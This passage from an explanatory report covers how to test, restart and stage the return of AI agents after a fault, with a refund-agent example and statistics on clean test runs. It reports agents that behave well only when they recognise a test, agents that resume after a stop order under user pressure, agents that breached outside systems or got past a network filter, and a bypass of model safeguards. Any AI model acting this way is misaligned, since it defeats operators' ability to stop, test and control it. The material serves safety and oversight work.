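The stop function also needs a new test, because the correction has changed the system. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) collected 13 public reports, from March 2025 to May 2026, of failures in the stop, replay and cancel functions of agent software. In one, a resumed job started again from the beginning, and in another, a cancelled task ran to completion. The collection over-represents the framework with the largest public list of faults and gives no failure rate, but it shows that users encounter these faults outside laboratories. Process plants have to test their emergency shutdown systems and record the date, the tester, the equipment and the result. The shop could do the same, and keep the agent stopped until the shop has repaired any defect.

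### How many clean runs a correction needs

Engineers usually test a correction by running the system many times and looking for the fault. How much a clean result proves depends on the number of runs. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

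(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A failure rate above 3/*n* would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

Suppose the refund agent made one wrong payment in 500 test runs before the correction. Bounding the new rate at one in 500 takes about 1,500 clean runs. Only 500 would be too few, because an agent that still fails at the old rate has a 37% chance of passing them all.

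Even 1,500 clean runs show only that the fault is probably no more common than it seemed before. Showing that it is ten times rarer takes 15,000 clean runs. One failure in 500 runs is also a poor estimate of the old rate, because it is compatible with anything from about one in 20,000 to one in 90. If the true rate was one in 5,000, the uncorrected agent would pass 1,500 runs about 74% of the time, so the clean result would be almost no evidence that the correction worked.

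If one of the 1,500 runs fails, the bound on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and getting back to one in 500 takes roughly 2,400 runs in total, with no further failure. This calculation assumes the failure is unrelated to the original fault. If the original fault recurs, the correction hasn't worked, and more runs won't help.

Knowing the cause makes testing much cheaper. Suppose one customer in 500 sends a malicious message, and the agent overpays only when it reads one. Engineers can then give the corrected agent 300 such messages. If it handles them all, its failure rate with a malicious message is probably below 1%, and its rate over all customers is below

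1/500 × 1/100 = 1/50,000.

Reaching the same bound with ordinary requests would take 150,000 runs. Testing with 300 malicious messages instead is enough only if the explanation is right, because those messages do not test for a fault in the currency conversion.

### When clean runs mislead

The bound assumes that the runs are independent. If engineers run 50 different cases 30 times each, they have 1,500 runs. But if the outcome depends almost entirely on the case, those runs are equivalent to only 50 independent ones, and the bound is 6%. Running new cases is therefore more useful than repeating the same ones.

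The tests also have to resemble real use. If they leave out a kind of request that makes up a fifth of real use, such as messages in another language, the bound doesn't apply to that fifth. Attackers make the mismatch worse because they look for whatever the correction missed, so a filter that blocks 300 known messages may fail against the first new one written to get past it.

A system that can recognise tests poses a harder problem. If the agent behaves well in runs that look like tests and carelessly in the others, only the others are evidence about real use. If nine out of ten runs were recognisable, only 150 of 1,500 clean runs would count, and the bound would be 2% instead of 0.2%. Nobody knows the fraction for a given system, though the ratings that Biyani and colleagues collected suggest that standard benchmarks are easy to recognise.

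Engineers can make tests harder for the agent to recognise by replaying real requests and intercepting its tool calls, so that it appears to pay customers but no money moves. However, the recorded customers can't answer new questions, and the agent may notice that an order is three weeks old. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from real use under tight limits.

### Restarting when the cause is unknown

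Sometimes investigators never find the cause. The fault may have happened once and left too little evidence, or the model may have sampled an unlikely word that it would not sample again in a thousand attempts. If operators refused every such restart, useful systems would stay off permanently, but restarting the agent unchanged risks the same damage.

A compromise is to restart with limits that make a repeat tolerable. Let *r* be a pessimistic estimate of the failure rate, *N* the number of actions a day, *H* the most that one failure can now cost, and *B* the daily cost of staying stopped. A restart is reasonable when

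*rNH* < *B*.

The refund agent failed once in 500 runs, so a pessimistic estimate of its failure rate is about 0.95%. With 200 refunds a night, the shop should expect up to about two failures. If the payment company refuses any refund from the agent above £50, those failures cost at most about £95 a night. A clerk doing the work by hand costs £200, so the restart is worthwhile. If the agent could also delete the customer database, *H* would be far too large to justify a restart.

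The rule works for random faults, but not when an attacker may still be inside the system or an agent may be working against its operators. Every action could then go wrong together, and the harm could fall outside the limit. In those cases, an unknown cause is a good reason to replace the system.

Tomašev and colleagues require an anomaly to be classified and contained before a system resumes after an automatic halt. This is a lower standard than understanding the cause. It seems sufficient for a burst of traffic, where staff know what kind of event it was even if they don't know who started it. It is too low for a wrong payment, because staff can classify the error without knowing whether it came from a stale price, a hostile message or a misreading by the model, and each needs a different correction.

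If the cause of the failure is still unknown, the restart should also help to find it. The shop can record more than usual, such as every input to the model, so that it has better evidence if the system fails again. It should decide beforehand to end the attempt after a second failure, because otherwise people can use each restart to justify the next.

### Resuming quickly after a false alarm

If the alarm was false, the shop has no fault to correct or fix to test, so it should be able to resume in minutes.

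It is hard to know whether an alarm was false. In the earlier example of a hundred agents, only one alarm in 260 was genuine, so an employee who cleared every alarm without looking would be right 99.6% of the time and would still release the one dangerous agent. To clear an alarm, the employee needs to explain what triggered it and why that was harmless, for example that the monitor flagged a £900 refund and the customer had returned a £900 sofa. Finding nothing wrong is not enough, especially after a five-minute search.

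Some of the six conditions still apply, because the stop itself may have changed things. A payment request may have timed out during the pause, a key may have expired, or a customer may have cancelled the order that the agent was about to refund. Software can check for these changes after a ten-minute pause, but after a weekend a person should also review the pending work.

Mild stops can end automatically. The machinery directive lets a machine in automatic mode restart without intervention if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. By the same reasoning, an agent that a monitor has slowed to a tenth of its speed could return to normal once software verifies a harmless explanation for the alarm, such as a scheduled sale that doubled the number of refunds.

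### Whether an agent waits for clearance

An agent that stops when told to may still start again too early. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models for this and fifteen other kinds of unsafe behaviour, using simulated tools. In its "Interruption Failure" scenarios, the agent is partway through a job in a workplace such as a warehouse, laboratory or commercial kitchen when someone with authority orders it to stop, pause or wait for a review.

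Another AI model then plays a user who pressures the agent to continue. The user may say that the deadline is close, that the job is almost finished or that the review is a formality, but may not falsely claim that the agent has been cleared to resume. To pass, the agent has to hold the pending operations, save its progress, report that it has paused and wait for explicit permission to resume. It fails if it finishes the current step before pausing, or if it acknowledges the pause but keeps using its tools.

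Each model faced 67 such scenarios twice, once with instructions that it was trusted to work independently and once with a warning about unsafe actions, for a total of 134 tests per model. Four AI models served as judges. According to one of them, Llama 4 Maverick, the agents behaved unsafely in 12.3% of the tests on average. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, accounts for most of this with a rate of 91.0%, and without it the average is about 5%. Doubao Seed 1.6 failed 24.6% of its tests, and the other ten models failed fewer than 10%. Three of those ten, GLM-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, never failed.

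By the 3/*n* rule, a model with no failures in 134 tests could still have a failure rate of up to about 2.2%, or about 4.5% if the two versions of each scenario count as one test. An operator running a hundred agents on such a model could therefore still see a few of them resume without clearance under this kind of pressure.

The judge is a weak point. Llama 4 Maverick also marked as unsafe 84.7% of the tests in a neighbouring category, where the agent has to change its behaviour after receiving a correction. The main judge, GPT-5.4, placed that category among the less risky ones, so the two must have applied the criteria very differently. Both judges' verdicts showed that failures to wait for clearance are relatively rare. In a separate check across all 16 categories, pairs of people gave the same verdict on 80% of the test records, and individual people's verdicts matched GPT-5.4's 78.1%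 of the time, which leaves considerable room for error in any single category.

The tests were also short, with at most four turns each. Jia and colleagues examined four failures to wait in detail, and in all four the agent held out for at least two turns before giving in. When they repeated 180 scenarios from all the categories with up to ten turns, the overall share of unsafe behaviour rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. A real user with a deadline may press the agent for longer.

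Jia and colleagues suggest an "interrupt latch", a setting that disables the tools an agent would need to continue and that the agent cannot bypass. In the shop, the latch can be the missing payment key. Issuing a new key then clears the agent to resume. Until that happens, the agent cannot take payments, even if an impatient customer persuades it to carry on.

### The restarts of 2026

Companies and governments had to make several such decisions in 2026. The best documented is the return of Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, which Anthropic had withdrawn after the US Commerce Department's order of 12 June. Perez reports that the government issued the order because someone had demonstrated a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

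Anthropic trained its new filter to block that method, and access returned in stages, ending with Fable 5's worldwide return on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Perez calls this a structured reopening. But the order is unpublished, so outsiders can't compare the evidence with the condition it was meant to satisfy. Blocking one demonstrated method is also little evidence that a filter would block methods nobody had yet demonstrated. The evidence was therefore well matched to a concern about that single method, but weak if the government was concerned that people could get around the safeguards at all.

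In the other cases, companies paused their own work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced on 18 August a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. It restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Resuming the smaller work first is a form of staged return, because the run in which a mistake would matter most restarts last.

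Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The narrow scope limited the disruption, but it depended on Anthropic knowing which environments were risky.

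OpenAI's September pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traces the pause to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. The cause matters for the restart because a better network filter would address the first problem but perhaps not the second.

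OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Setting a condition instead of a date is sensible, but nobody outside the company can tell when this condition has been met. An outsider could check a condition such as "The new filter stops every one of 3,000 attempts to reach an outside server."

In the Fable case, a government agency ordered the stop, while in the other cases the company running the system decided both when to stop and when to resume. Outside evaluators could make such decisions easier to trust. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman committed his company to the arrangement. As Perez observes, the proposals concern the pace of development and do not settle the conditions for stopping a running system. The same evaluators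 could still examine the evidence for a restart if the companies gave them access to it and let them say publicly whether it was sufficient.

### Returning in stages

Testing before a restart cannot cover everything that happens in use, so a careful operator returns a system to service in steps. Each step exposes the system to more of the real world than the last, while limits keep the damage small if something goes wrong. The refund agent could return in four steps.

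| Stage | What the agent may do | When it moves on | When it falls back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test | Handle recorded and invented cases with a simulated payment service | After 1,500 varied cases and 300 hostile messages without a wrong amount, and a successful trial stop | If the original fault appears, the investigation reopens |
| Limited permissions | Propose refunds for real customers, which a clerk checks and pays | After 600 correct proposals in a row | After a wrong proposal that nobody can explain, it returns to the isolated test |
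| Few users | Pay refunds of up to £50 to one customer in ten | After two weeks without an unexplained overpayment or a monitoring failure | After either of these, it returns to making proposals |
| Full service | Pay all refunds within the normal limits | | After an unexplained overpayment, it returns to few users |

If the original fault reappears at any stage, the agent should stop completely. The explanation used to justify the clearance was wrong or incomplete, so the evidence from the earlier stages is now weak.

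The second stage is valuable because the requests are real and the shop loses nothing if a proposal is wrong, provided the clerk really checks it. A clerk who has approved 400 correct amounts may stop reading them. The shop can test this by deliberately inserting wrong amounts. If the clerk catches 60 out of 60, the rate of missed errors is probably below 5%. This stage can't show how the agent behaves without a clerk, so an agent that behaves well only under supervision would pass it.

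The third stage does more to limit the shop's losses than to reveal faults. One customer in ten means 20 refunds a night, so even a faulty agent can pay out at most £1,000 a night. Over two weeks it pays 280 refunds. A fault that affects one refund in 20 would almost certainly appear in that time, but one that affects one in 500 has only a 43% chance of appearing. Collecting 1,500 refunds at this rate would take 75 nights. Because a rare fault can easily remain undetected until full service, the monitor and the stop have to stay in place then too.

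A strict condition for falling back will sometimes send back an agent that meets the standard. If the shop accepts one error in 1,000 refunds, an agent that meets this standard still has about a 24% chance of making at least one error in the two weeks. Sending it back to making proposals takes a few days of a clerk's time. A looser condition would be better for a hospital system if each step back disrupts patients' care, but its managers should choose the condition before the stage begins, when nobody is defending a launch date yet.

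Restarting with a random tenth of customers gives the fairest picture of later use, but it may include people for whom an error is too dangerous at this stage. When the pharmacy returns its prescription-checking agent to service, it shouldn't begin with patients who need insulin, because an error could harm them before anyone noticed. Starting with repeat prescriptions for skin cream teaches it little about insulin, so it then needs a further stage for urgent prescriptions, with a pharmacist checking each one.

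Other systems need different steps. A training run could restart with its tools disconnected, then use simulated tools, then get access to a short list of approved websites. Any attempt to reach something else would return it to an earlier stage. Driverless cars could start on a closed track, move to quiet streets with safety drivers, and then run in small numbers without them. A hosted model can return to one group of customers at a time, which also helps prevent overload.

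Software can order a return to an earlier stage immediately, as it can order a mild stop, because a mistake would do little harm. Moving to the next stage should require a deliberate decision by whoever has the authority to clear the system, after they review the results of the current stage. Each move forward gives the agent something new, such as a higher payment limit, and a good record under the old limit is only partial evidence of how it will behave under the new one.

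A fallback condition is useful only while the shop can still act on it. If the shop moves the clerk to another job on the agent's first day of full service, returning the agent to making proposals means finding someone to check them, and the manager will be tempted to explain away the next overpayment. The shop should keep the clerk available until the agent has been in full service long enough for a rare fault to appear. At 200 refunds a night, a fault that affects one refund in 500 has about a 95% chance of appearing within eight nights, while one that affects one in 5,000 needs about 75 nights to reach the same chance.
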